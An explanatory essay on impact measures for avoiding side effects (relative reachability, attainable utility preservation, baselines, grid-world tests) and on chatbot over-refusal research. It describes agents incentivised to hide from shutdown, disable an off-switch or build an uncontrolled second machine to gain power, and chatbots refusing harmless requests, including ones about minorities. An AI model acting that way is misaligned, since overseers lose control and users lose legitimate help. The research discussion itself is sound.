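A robot told to cross a room will break a vase if the shortest route runs through it and its reward doesn't penalize breaking it. Its designer could add penalties for breaking vases, scratching the floor and stepping on the cat, but could never list every possible harm. In the late 2010s, several AI safety researchers tried to replace such lists with an impact measure, a single penalty on how far an agent changes the world beyond what its task requires.

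An impact measure is an elimination objective added to an ordinary goal. On its own, it would favour a robot that never moved, so the task reward has to outweigh it often enough for the robot to do its task. Balancing the two is only part of the difficulty, because some of the penalties researchers tried made agents cause harm that agents without a penalty did not.

### How heavy the penalty should be

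Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, that a side effect is an impact the agent doesn't need for its objective. Breaking the vase is a side effect of crossing the room, because the robot could have gone round it. Breaking eggs is not a side effect of making an omelette. A flat rule against irreversible changes would forbid both, so Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. At each step the agent receives

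r − β × d(s; s′).

Here r is the task reward, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ is the baseline state the designer compares with s. The term d is the deviation between s and s′, and β is its weight.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for walking around the vase, which disturbs the room by 0.2, and 1.1 for walking through it, which is quicker but disturbs the room by 0.5. Standing still earns 0 and disturbs the room by 0.

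| Weight β | Through the vase | Round the vase | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 6 | −1.9 | −0.2 | 0 |

The careful walk scores 1 − 0.2β, so the robot takes the no-op instead once β passes 5. When β is below about 0.33, the robot breaks the vase. It behaves as the designer wants only when β is between these two values.

Such weights may not exist, because a careful plan can score highest only if it earns more task reward per unit of disturbance than the harmful plan does. In the example, the careful plan earns 5 per unit and the harmful plan earns 2.2. If the long way round disturbed the room by 0.48 instead of 0.2, it would earn about 2.1 per unit, and raising the weight would switch the robot directly from breaking the vase to standing still.

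In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste the plant releases. One reaction releases a small amount of poison, and another releases a larger amount of harmless oxygen. If both make the product equally fast, the system chooses the reaction that releases poison, unless the penalty is weighted so heavily that the system shuts the plant down.

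Even when a good weight exists, a designer has to find it. The usual advice is to start with a heavy penalty and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues object that a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps may jump over the useful range. For example, a designer who tried weights of 12, 6 and 0 on the robot above would see it stand still twice and then break the vase.

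### Measuring the change

One way to measure a change is by how hard it would be to undo. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It equals γᴺ if the agent needs N steps to get from x to y, and 0 if it can never get there. With γ at 0.99, a state 100 steps away has a reachability of about 0.37. The unreachability measure is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state. It is 0 if the agent is in the baseline state and 1 if it can't get back. A robot that has broken one vase beyond repair already has the maximum penalty, so it can break a hundred more without increasing the penalty.

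Krakovna and colleagues' answer is relative reachability, which looks at every state the agent might want to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all possible states x. For each x, the formula takes how easily the agent could have reached x from the baseline and subtracts how easily it can reach x now. The formula replaces negative differences with 0, so it counts losses and ignores gains. Dividing by |S|, the number of states, turns the total into an average.

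Suppose the room has 10 possible arrangements, 6 of them with the vase intact, and the robot could reach them all. Without discounting, breaking the vase makes those 6 unreachable and incurs a penalty of 0.6, while walking round it incurs none. If the robot can glue the vase together in 20 steps, the undiscounted penalty is zero, but the discounted version still penalizes the delay. An intact arrangement that was 1 step away is now 21 steps away, so its reachability falls from 0.99 to 0.81.

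Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare goals instead of states. They give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions that it does not pursue, and they penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them. Under this method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), an agent that takes action a in state s receives

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

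R is the task reward, ∅ is the no-op and λ is the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect from auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then did its best at that goal. The top of the fraction adds up the sizes of the changes that the action makes to these values, compared with doing nothing. The bottom is the agent's total ability if it does nothing, so the fraction measures the changes relative to that ability. For example, if two auxiliary goals have values of 10 and 6 after the no-op and 7 and 8 after some action, the changes are 3 and 2, and the fraction is 5 ÷ 16 = 0.31. At Turner and colleagues' usual λ of 0.67, the penalty is about 0.21.

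They drew the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough in their tests. A broken vase spoils every goal that involves the vase, so a few goals nobody cares about can still reveal damage to the ones people value.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage agents from evading shutdown. An agent that expects its operators to turn it off can keep its abilities by hiding in the factory, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. AUP penalises any difference from the no-op, the action of doing nothing. Here the no-op leads to shutdown, so hiding incurs a large penalty.

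AUP's null solution appears once the penalty weight λ exceeds 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve nothing on any auxiliary goal. Every Qᵢ(s, a) is then zero, the fraction equals 1, and the reward for a task worth 1 is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, this reward is negative, so the agent never finishes, whichever auxiliary goals it has. Counting the end of an episode as zero, which led the clifftop robot to jump, here keeps the agent from ending an episode it should end.

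### What to compare the world with

The choice of baseline decides which changes count against the agent. If the baseline is the starting state, which is the obvious choice, the agent can be penalized for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. Once the customer has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that has sushi in it. The penalty counts this loss against the agent, so the agent can avoid the penalty by pushing the dish off the belt before the customer gets it.

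This behaviour is called interference, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines it formally. The definition sets the task reward to zero, so that only the term for side effects is left. The agent has an incentive to interfere if it can then score higher by departing from the default than by following it.

The paper's smallest example has two states. The world changes permanently from the first to the second unless the agent stops it, and the agent earns reward for being able to complete an unknown future task, which is to reach one of the two states. The agent will stop the change if F₁ > (1 − γ) × F₂, where F₁ and F₂ are the probabilities that the task is to reach the first and second states. If γ is 0.99, the agent lets the change happen only if the second task is at least 100 times as likely as the first. An agent like this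 would resist almost any irreversible event, even a person eating lunch.

The second baseline is inaction from the start, the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to stop him. But this baseline gives the agent a reason to undo its own good work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another test, a vase is heading for the end of a belt, where it will break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so every further step with the vase intact counts as a deviation. If the penalty is 2 points per step, an agent that keeps the vase safe for the 20 steps of an episode loses 40 points and ends with 10. An agent that puts the vase back on the belt after two steps loses only 4 and ends with 46.

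Turner and colleagues use a third baseline, stepwise inaction, to avoid offsetting. It compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that one step. The agent then incurs a penalty for lifting the vase only once, when it earns the reward. After that, the safe vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back would be a new deviation.

A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing at that step can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact when the comparison is made. By the time it lands, it would break whether or not the agent acted at that step. An inaction rollout fixes this by simulating the agent doing nothing for a while after the action. The penalty then compares this with a simulation in which the agent also did nothing at the original step. The vase breaks only in the first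 simulation, so the comparison detects the effect of dropping it.

Rollouts account for the falling vase, but they can leave the agent with no incentive to prevent damage that it could still prevent. Suppose an agent has to go to the shop, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. The penalty for a broken vase is 0.6. The agent incurs this penalty as soon as it opens the door, because if it did nothing from then on, the door would stay open and the vase would break. Closing the door takes an extra step and doesn't reduce the penalty, so the agent leaves the door open.

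*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a worse case. A car accelerates towards its destination and will keep rolling unless it brakes. The light ahead is red and a pedestrian is crossing. The car incurred the penalty for the collision when it accelerated, so running the light is now the default and adds no penalty, while braking might. Using inaction from the start as the baseline gets both cases right, because under that baseline the agent is still at home with the door shut, or the car is still parked.

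So offsetting is desirable when it undoes a step towards the task, as closing the door does, but a fault when it undoes the purpose of the task, as putting the vase back on the belt does. Krakovna proposes returning to the baseline of inaction from the start and using the task reward to protect the task's purpose, for instance by giving the agent a point for every step on which the vase is intact.

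Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore other damage that comes with the finished task. Second, some tasks have no moment of completion. Third, an agent that earns points for as long as the vase is safe has a reason to resist being switched off, so this repair to the penalty reintroduces the survival bias described in the previous section.

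### Results in the grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested their designs in the sushi restaurant, on the vase belt and in a room where a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route in that room pushes the box into a corner for good, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable. Relative reachability, with discounting, gave these results:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
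| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Passes | Passes |
| Inaction from the start | Passes | Puts the vase back | Passes |
| Stepwise inaction | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Relative reachability without discounting also passed the vase test with inaction from the start as the baseline, because lifting the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty that the agent could later avoid. The unreachability measure failed the box test with every baseline. Any push leaves the agent on the far side of the box and unable to restore the original position, so both routes incur the maximum penalty and the agent takes the shorter one.

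An agent with no penalty did well in two of the three tests. On a scale where 0 is the harmful behaviour and 1 is the best, it scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test. Adding a penalty could lower either score to 0. The box test was the only one in which a penalty prevented damage that an agent without one would have done.

The passes also depended on weights chosen with a measure that designers outside a laboratory don't have. For each penalty in each world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what they really wanted. The experiments show that a good weight existed, but not that someone without that measure could have found it.

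Turner and colleagues ran five tests, which involved a crate that could get stuck in a corner, a vase to rescue from a conveyor belt, a person pacing in the agent's path, an off-switch that the agent could disable, and a pallet that the agent should not block on its way to a person.

| Design | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| AUP with stepwise inaction and rollouts | None |
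| AUP with the starting state as baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP with inaction from the start | Vase |
| AUP that penalises losses only | Off-switch |
| AUP without a model of the future | Off-switch |
| Relative reachability with inaction from the start | Off-switch, vase |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass every test if it used their baseline and also penalised gains, so they attribute AUP's better record mainly to those two choices.

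In the off-switch test, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch. The best result is therefore to leave the switch alone and fail the task, so an agent that never moved would get a perfect score. AUP without a model of the future left the switch alone when λ was above 1, but at those weights it also never reached a goal in any of the worlds.

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues replaces the penalty with a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. They prove that in a world without chance events, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline, so using a reward instead of a penalty makes no difference in itself. However, their rule for choosing the weight is an improvement. They used the highest weight at which the agent still earned its full task reward, which excludes the null solution without requiring the designer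 to know what damage to look for. The designer does need somewhere safe to test the weights.

When the reward was computed exactly, an agent with an inaction baseline caused no side effects and left the sushi alone. Without the baseline, it took the sushi every time. In a puzzle with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, so a small neural network was used to estimate the reward. The agent then caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the reward.

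### When letting go of the wheel counts as doing nothing

All these designs treat the no-op as harmless. A cleaning robot can usually stop without hurting anyone, but a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2018. They point out that if doing nothing would cause a crash at every moment, the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

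AUP can even penalize an agent for steering the car away from a crash. Suppose there is one auxiliary goal, worth 10 if the agent steers and 1 if it lets go of the wheel and crashes. Letting go gets a penalty of zero, while steering gets a penalty of (10 − 1) ÷ 1 = 9, which at a λ of 0.67 takes about 6 points off the agent's reward. Under the formula, a crash is much like a shutdown, and AUP discourages agents from avoiding shutdown. Relative reachability would not penalize steering, since it ignores gains, but it also would not deter the agent that hides from its operators.

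Lindner and colleagues add that inaction from the start is no safer when an agent takes over a car that is already moving. Rollouts have a related flaw because they simulate the agent doing nothing after its next action. An agent considering a jump therefore cannot take into account that it would also prepare to land.

The designers answer that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, not a safe course of action. Its purpose, according to the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, is to filter out events that the agent did not cause. When a commenter on Krakovna's post suggested treating good and bad defaults differently, she compared doing nothing with never deploying the agent. On this view, if someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact on the world.

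That reply works for the sushi and for a death on the far side of town, but it works less well for the car at the red light, which is moving only because the agent accelerated. Stepwise inaction treats the car's motion as a given, so the agent isn't penalized for the results of its own earlier choices. A better default for a car would be to follow the road, but Krakovna and colleagues concede that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

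### Whether a measure can do without human values

Impact measures attracted researchers partly because they seemed to avoid having to tell a machine what people value. Arbital's *Low impact* expresses the hope that the idea of having fewer side effects has a simple core that a system could learn from a manageable amount of training, but it also notes that deciding which features of the world matter is itself a value judgement.

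The physical size of a side effect is a poor guide to how much it matters. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) retells the case of an AI system that calculates that its actions have shifted the Earth's balance very slightly, enough to alter the planets' orbits in a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. Small actions also have large consequences. Lifting a finger disturbs the air, which changes the weather and delays a conception somewhere by a few seconds, so a different person is born.

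The penalty's weight is hard to set when even ordinary actions have far-reaching effects. Lindner and colleagues argue that a penalty strict enough to stop an agent from causing a hurricane may also stop it from walking, since both change the weather everywhere. Relaxing the penalty enough to permit walking may let the agent cause the hurricane. The problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction, because they foresee more of the consequences of each action.

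Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities instead of single futures, an idea from earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein. Walking across a room changes which storms occur but hardly changes the chance of a storm in any given place, whereas steering a storm towards a city changes that chance a great deal. Comparing probabilities would therefore remove much of the pressure towards inaction. It would not help with the chemical plant, where the agent can predict both kinds of waste and the measure has no information about which one is poisonous.

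Krakovna granted in the AXRP interview that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of what people want, but didn't think it needed to be independent. A designer could give some states more weight than others, perhaps learning the weights from human feedback. But a system that has to learn human preferences anyway might as well learn all of them and do without an impact measure. Krakovna's tentative answer is that a separate term for low impact would make the reward easier for people to inspect.

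In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner distinguishes two jobs for an impact measure. The first is to stop a very capable agent from seizing power. Turner thinks this may need no information about human values, because power is useful for almost any goal. The second is to prevent ordinary damage. Turner accepts that doing this fully does require information about human values, for instance to treat running over cats differently from running over pigeons. AUP would also not penalize the agent for a vase that breaks on the other side of the planet, where it makes no difference to what the agent can do.

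Attainable utility preservation (AUP) limits what the agent itself is able to do, which leaves a known loophole. Naiff and Goel report an argument that the agent could build a second machine, outside its own control, and let that machine acquire the power. This loophole avoids the penalty for gaining ability but not the penalty for losing it, so it undermines the part of AUP that was supposed to make an agent accept shutdown.

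Turner, writing as TurnTrout, gave a 65 per cent chance that some version of AUP solves side effects for agents below human ability across an extremely wide range of real tasks, and a 25 per cent chance that some simple formula prevents catastrophes. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* lists reasons for doubt, including that useful work may be much harder to get from low-impact agents and that competition rewards people who cut corners on safety. These two problems reinforce each other, because a company whose careful robot does less than a rival's has a reason to lower the penalty's weight, which puts the vase at risk again.

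### From grid worlds to language-model agents

The largest early test of AUP used SafeLife, a set of tasks in big, randomly generated worlds where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to complete its tasks while avoiding many side effects, with only a modest loss of efficiency. This is the best evidence that the approach can work outside hand-built puzzles without making the agent passive. However, SafeLife is a simulation with a well-defined no-op, which the real world seldom has.

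Later work has kept the basic design. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline because it never penalises one action twice and never penalises the agent for not acting, two of the reasons Turner and colleagues gave in 2019. Its method penalises only changes for the worse, which the agent identifies by estimating the value of states in imagined situations.

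Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare an agent's performance with inaction but don't make inaction the goal. Their baseline is the value, by human preferences, of a world in which nobody deploys the agent. Any outcome below the baseline is detrimental, but some, such as a robot knocking over a vase, are too minor to be catastrophic. They therefore add a lower reference point, the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a world whose state is random at every step. If the baseline is worth 100 and the random world 0, breaking a vase might lower the value to 99.9, and wiping out most of what people had built might lower it to 10. An agent that transformed the world for the better would score above 100, whereas an impact measure would penalise it. Because the definition depends entirely on human preferences,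 a designer who uses it still has to specify them.

Side effects have become a practical problem because language-model agents can call software tools to send messages or delete files. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied these agents' risky actions through evaluation, for instance by having another language model imitate the tools so that mistakes do no damage. Other safeguards work while the agent is running, either by granting each tool call only the permissions it needs or by blocking calls that are hard to reverse. A widely used standard for connecting models to tools lets providers label their tools as read-only or destructive, but the labels are advisory.

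These safeguards are closer to constraints than to a weighted penalty, and they run into the omelette problem again. Sending an email is irreversible, so an agent barred from every irreversible call could never send one. The labels help because they record a person's judgement about which actions are dangerous, which a value-free measure lacks. Li and Shi relied on the same kind of judgement when they penalised destructive commands, and they avoided the inaction trap by keeping a reward for finishing the task.

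An agent that is unsure about a risky call can also ask the user. If a user wants to message "Sam" and has two contacts with that name, guessing may send private news to the wrong person, and doing nothing leaves the job undone. *Small agents should know what their tools do* tested requests with ambiguous contacts, and none of the trained versions of the agent learned to ask which contact the user meant. Earlier work that it cites did teach models to ask, by training them on conversations in which the model asked for clarification.

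## Training chatbots to be harmless

Companies train chatbots to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons and abuse. A chatbot trained this way can still answer a harmful request unsafely (harmful compliance), or it can refuse a harmless one (over-refusal). If the only goal is to minimize harm, over-refusal is not penalized, and a chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

### The evasive assistants of 2022

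Anthropic's early assistants drifted towards refusing too much. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company trained them. Paid online workers talked to a model and saw two replies at each step. Some asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. A second network, the preference model, learned from these choices to score helpful replies higher and harmful ones lower, and its scores became the assistant's reward.

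Workers asked to pick the more harmful of two replies are unlikely to pick an evasive one. If one reply sets out the arguments about abortion and the other changes the subject, they will probably pick the first. The preference model then learns to score evasion highly, even where a good answer was possible.

Preference models trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at identifying the more helpful of two replies, which means they tended to favour the less helpful one. Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons largely solved this problem, and larger preference models were less affected by an uneven mixture of the two.

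The assistant was still too evasive. According to Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, it often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They trace this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasion as a response to harmful requests. An assistant that answered every question with "I don't know", they point out, would be harmless and completely useless. (It would also never get a fact wrong.)

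Suppose a chatbot's only reward is minus the probability that a grader will call its reply harmful. A refusal scores 0. A careful answer about how much paracetamol an adult can safely take might have a 1 per cent chance of being called harmful, so it scores −0.01. Naming the capital of France carries no risk, so it also scores 0. Refusing therefore scores at least as high as answering on every question.

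A reward for helpfulness breaks the ties, but the relative weights of helpfulness and harm still matter, as the weights did for the robot and the vase. Suppose a good answer scores 0.8, a refusal scores 0, and the penalty is λ times the probability of harm. Answering the paracetamol question, which carries a 1 per cent risk, scores 0.8 − 0.01λ, so it beats refusing as long as λ is below 80. If a question about a famous poisoning case carries a 20 per cent risk, answering it beats refusing only when λ is below 4. When λ is 10, the chatbot will discuss paracetamol but not the poisoning.

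Anthropic tried to get rid of the evasion with Constitutional AI. A model that had been trained only to be helpful answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. When asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, it first recommended an app. Its revised answer called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. Anthropic trained the model on the revised answers, then had an AI system judge which of two replies better followed a principle. These judgments replaced the crowdworkers' ratings of harm, but people still rated helpfulness.

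New crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than the old one at any given level of helpfulness. However, Anthropic had told these workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. This put the old assistant at a disadvantage, because it had learned from raters who rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may have come from the better instruction, which Anthropic could have given raters without a constitution.

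### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Developers now commonly train chatbots on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with answers. Every example is correct, yet the models still refuse some harmless requests. One reason is that most of the words in a harmful request are harmless, and training can tie them to refusal too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls such wording a "refusal trigger". For example, training a model to refuse a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents also teaches it to refuse questions about filing cabinets, documents and offices.

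Xue and colleagues had another language model strip the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. The filing-cabinet request became a question about how to get documents out of a cabinet legally and securely. They then loosened the wording in stages, until the question was only about obtaining documents safely in an office. The table gives refusal rates, in per cent, for a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had its safety training removed beforehand:

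| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals alone | Trained with 80% of the weight on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 4 | 100 | 71 |
| Close paraphrase | 3 | 100 | 71 |
| Loosest paraphrase | 2 | 96 | 45 |

Training on refusals alone led the model to refuse nearly all harmless requests that were worded like harmful ones. Adding ordinary answers to the training data reduced these refusals, but it helped least when the wording was closest to that of the harmful request.

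As a remedy, Xue and colleagues propose training the model to answer the triggers themselves. They compared 248 examples made this way with about 22,000 ordinary questions and answers. The Llama model refused 96 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems when trained with the ordinary examples, and 1 per cent when trained with the triggers. On a hard set of harmless requests that look dangerous, refusals fell from almost 100 per cent to 59 per cent, still far above the 17 per cent before safety training. Safety suffered a little, as the model failed to refuse 8 per cent of the harmful requests in one test instead of 1 per cent. The tests detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they would have counted an evasive reply without an apology as an answer.

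Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe the same spread mathematically. When a model learns to give reply y to prompt x, the probability that it gives the same reply to another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity K(x′, x):

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x).

K measures how strongly training a model on one prompt affects its response to another. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between toxic prompts and harmless prompts that look toxic, such as a manager's question about eliminating jobs. K stayed high throughout training, so teaching the model to refuse toxic prompts also made it more likely to refuse these harmless ones.

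Researchers trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models refused more than 90 per cent of toxic prompts, but all three refused more than 20 per cent of harmless prompts that looked toxic. Partway through training, the smallest model assigned a probability of about 10 per cent to a set of stock refusals when asked how a hurricane forms.

Adding toxic-looking prompts with correct answers to the training data should help, but Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain why it may not be enough. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in a direction given by its gradient. The gradients of harmful examples point in similar directions, so they add up, while those of harmless examples are more scattered. For example, 100 pushes of 0.1 total 10 if they share a direction, but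 only about 1 if their directions are unrelated. Chen and colleagues found that the combined push from harmful examples moves the model's responses to toxic-looking prompts more towards a refusal than towards the right answer.

Chen and colleagues' method finds the few directions that the harmful gradients share and removes those components from the gradients of the toxic-looking prompts. It leaves the harmful examples unchanged, because weakening them could make the model less safe. It also trains the model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts apart. They report that the method reduces over-refusal by up to 14 per cent more than the next-best method, without any loss of safety.

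The form of the refusal matters too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the replies in a safety dataset into a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reasons that follow it. They trained four models on different arrangements of the two parts. A model that had learned from complete replies refused to explain how to blow up a house and also how to blow up a balloon. A model that had learned from the reasons alone objected to the first request and answered the second. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

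| Replies used in training | Harmless requests answered (two tests) | Harmful requests answered (two tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reasons | 39 and 41 | 2 and 2 |
| Reasons, then refusal | 60 and 54 | 2 and 4 |
| Refusal alone | 48 and 44 | 3 and 2 |
| Reasons alone | 71 and 60 | 2 and 6 |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80 and 72 | 4 and 5 |

A stock refusal is the same for every harmful request, so a model can learn to produce it whenever a request contains a term like "blow up" or "kill". Reasons for refusing vary between requests, especially if they name the harmful act, and a model can't produce them without some understanding of what is wrong. Just moving the apology to the end of the reply helped a good deal, which fits earlier work, cited by Lu and colleagues, showing that the first word or so of a reply largely determines whether it will be a refusal.

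Kim and Kim describe the loss of safety as rare. But on a set of malicious instructions, harmful compliance rose from 2 to 6 per cent for Llama and from 0 to 6 per cent for Mistral when the models learned from reasons alone. It did not rise on prompts designed to defeat safety training. A developer might well accept this trade-off for most topics, but probably not for requests about nerve agents.

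### Whether over-refusal is the price of safety

These experiments could suggest that a safer chatbot has to refuse more harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested this in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* by measuring both kinds of failure in 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used four sets of prompts and collected more than 7 million replies. Two other language models judged each reply to be a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

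Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and harmful compliance is the share of toxic prompts that get an unsafe answer. Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two was −0.032, where −1 would mean a perfect trade-off and 0 no linear relation at all. These four models show how widely the results varied on OR-Bench, a test made up largely of harmless requests that look dangerous:

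| Model | Toxic requests given an unsafe answer (per cent) | Harmless requests refused (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 11.1 |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7 | 0.3 |

Qwen and Airavata don't fit the trade-off that Llama and DeepSeek suggest. Qwen, a Chinese model of about the same size, did better than Llama on both measures. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both, refusing two in five harmless requests and still giving unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the toxic ones.

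The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends heavily on Airavata. Without that model, the correlation in the published OR-Bench figures is about −0.38, a moderate trade-off, though with so few models it could still be chance. The judges' measurements of over-refusal correlated at 0.99, but their measurements of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.36, mostly because they disagreed about replies that gave partial help or added a disclaimer. This disagreement adds noise, which tends to hide a real relation.

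Qwen-2.5-7B has low rates of both unsafe answers and over-refusal, so a model can be made safe without refusing many harmless requests, regardless of the correlation between the two. Two larger Qwen models gave no unsafe answers on OR-Bench and refused less than 0.4 per cent of the harmless requests.

This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that refusals of toxic and toxic-looking prompts rose together as individual models were trained, because Al Hasan and Biswas compared finished models that different developers had trained in different ways. A developer who only adds more refusals to the training data will probably make the model safer but also cause over-refusal, while one who teaches the model to tell the two kinds of prompt apart can make it safer with much less over-refusal. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

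The measured rate at which chatbots refuse harmless requests also depends on the test. Some models that rarely refused on OR-Bench did so much more often on XSTest, a set of matched safe and unsafe prompts. XSTest includes questions like how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. When asked this, a Llama 2 model declined to explain how to harm any living being, "including a Python process". The audit tested only English prompts and no commercial chatbots.

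### Refusing to talk about people

A model can avoid producing hatred about a group by producing nothing about the group at all. When Al Hasan and Biswas gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and neutral statements about minorities, it refused 16.3 per cent of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5 per cent of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with an average of 8.6 per cent for all harmless prompts in the collection. In one case, a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, and the older Llama-3-8B declined to reply in case its response seemed discriminatory.

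Comparing refusal rates between groups can mislead if a larger share of one group's prompts is hateful, since a model that treated both groups alike would still refuse that group's prompts more often. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore recalculated each group's overall refusal rate as if its prompts had the same proportion of hateful ones as the whole collection. This changed the rates for Llama-3-8B by at most 1.2 percentage points. The figures of 16.3 and 11.5 per cent cover only harmless prompts, so the share of hateful prompts cannot explain the difference between them.

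Al Hasan and Biswas interpret these refusals as excessive protection, but Llama-3.1-8B's rates of harmful compliance give no sign that refusing harmless prompts about Jewish people more often made it any better at refusing hateful ones. One of its highest rates was on prompts about Jewish people, 0.19 per cent compared with 0.04 per cent for prompts about Muslims, though both rates are tiny and the judges disagreed about harm. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9 per cent of the toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any model.

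Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that safety datasets contain many examples of hatred against prominent groups and few against disabled people, though they can't confirm this from the models' behaviour. Refusal triggers would explain the other half of the pattern. If "Jewish" appears in training mainly in prompts that the model learns to refuse, the word itself becomes a reason to refuse.

The problem is older than chatbots. Developers used to filter a language model's training text, or steer its output, with a classifier that scored text for toxicity. Al Hasan and Biswas note that these classifiers often learned to treat the names of minorities as signs of abuse, because those names appeared so often in abusive examples. In 2021, Xu and colleagues found that detoxified models became worse at handling African American English and text that mentioned minority identities. The same year, Welbl and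 colleagues found that the simple methods they tested lowered automatic toxicity scores but also reduced the models' coverage of text about marginalised groups or in their dialects.

An automatic toxicity score cannot detect this loss, because a model that never mentions gay people gets the same score as one that discusses them decently. Much of the loss therefore fell on the groups the filters were supposed to protect.

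### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI changed the reward itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that training a model to decide whether to refuse makes its response depend too much on how a request sounds. The paper's example is a question about the electrical circuit needed to set off a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the question read like an engineering problem and refused when it sounded slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information.

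Their alternative judges the reply instead of the request. One network scores its safety, s, from 0 for a serious violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance. Another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

r = h × s.

A reply can be helpful either by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives and a clear explanation of what the model won't do. With some invented scores, the reward works like this:

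| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Useful answer without dangerous detail | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
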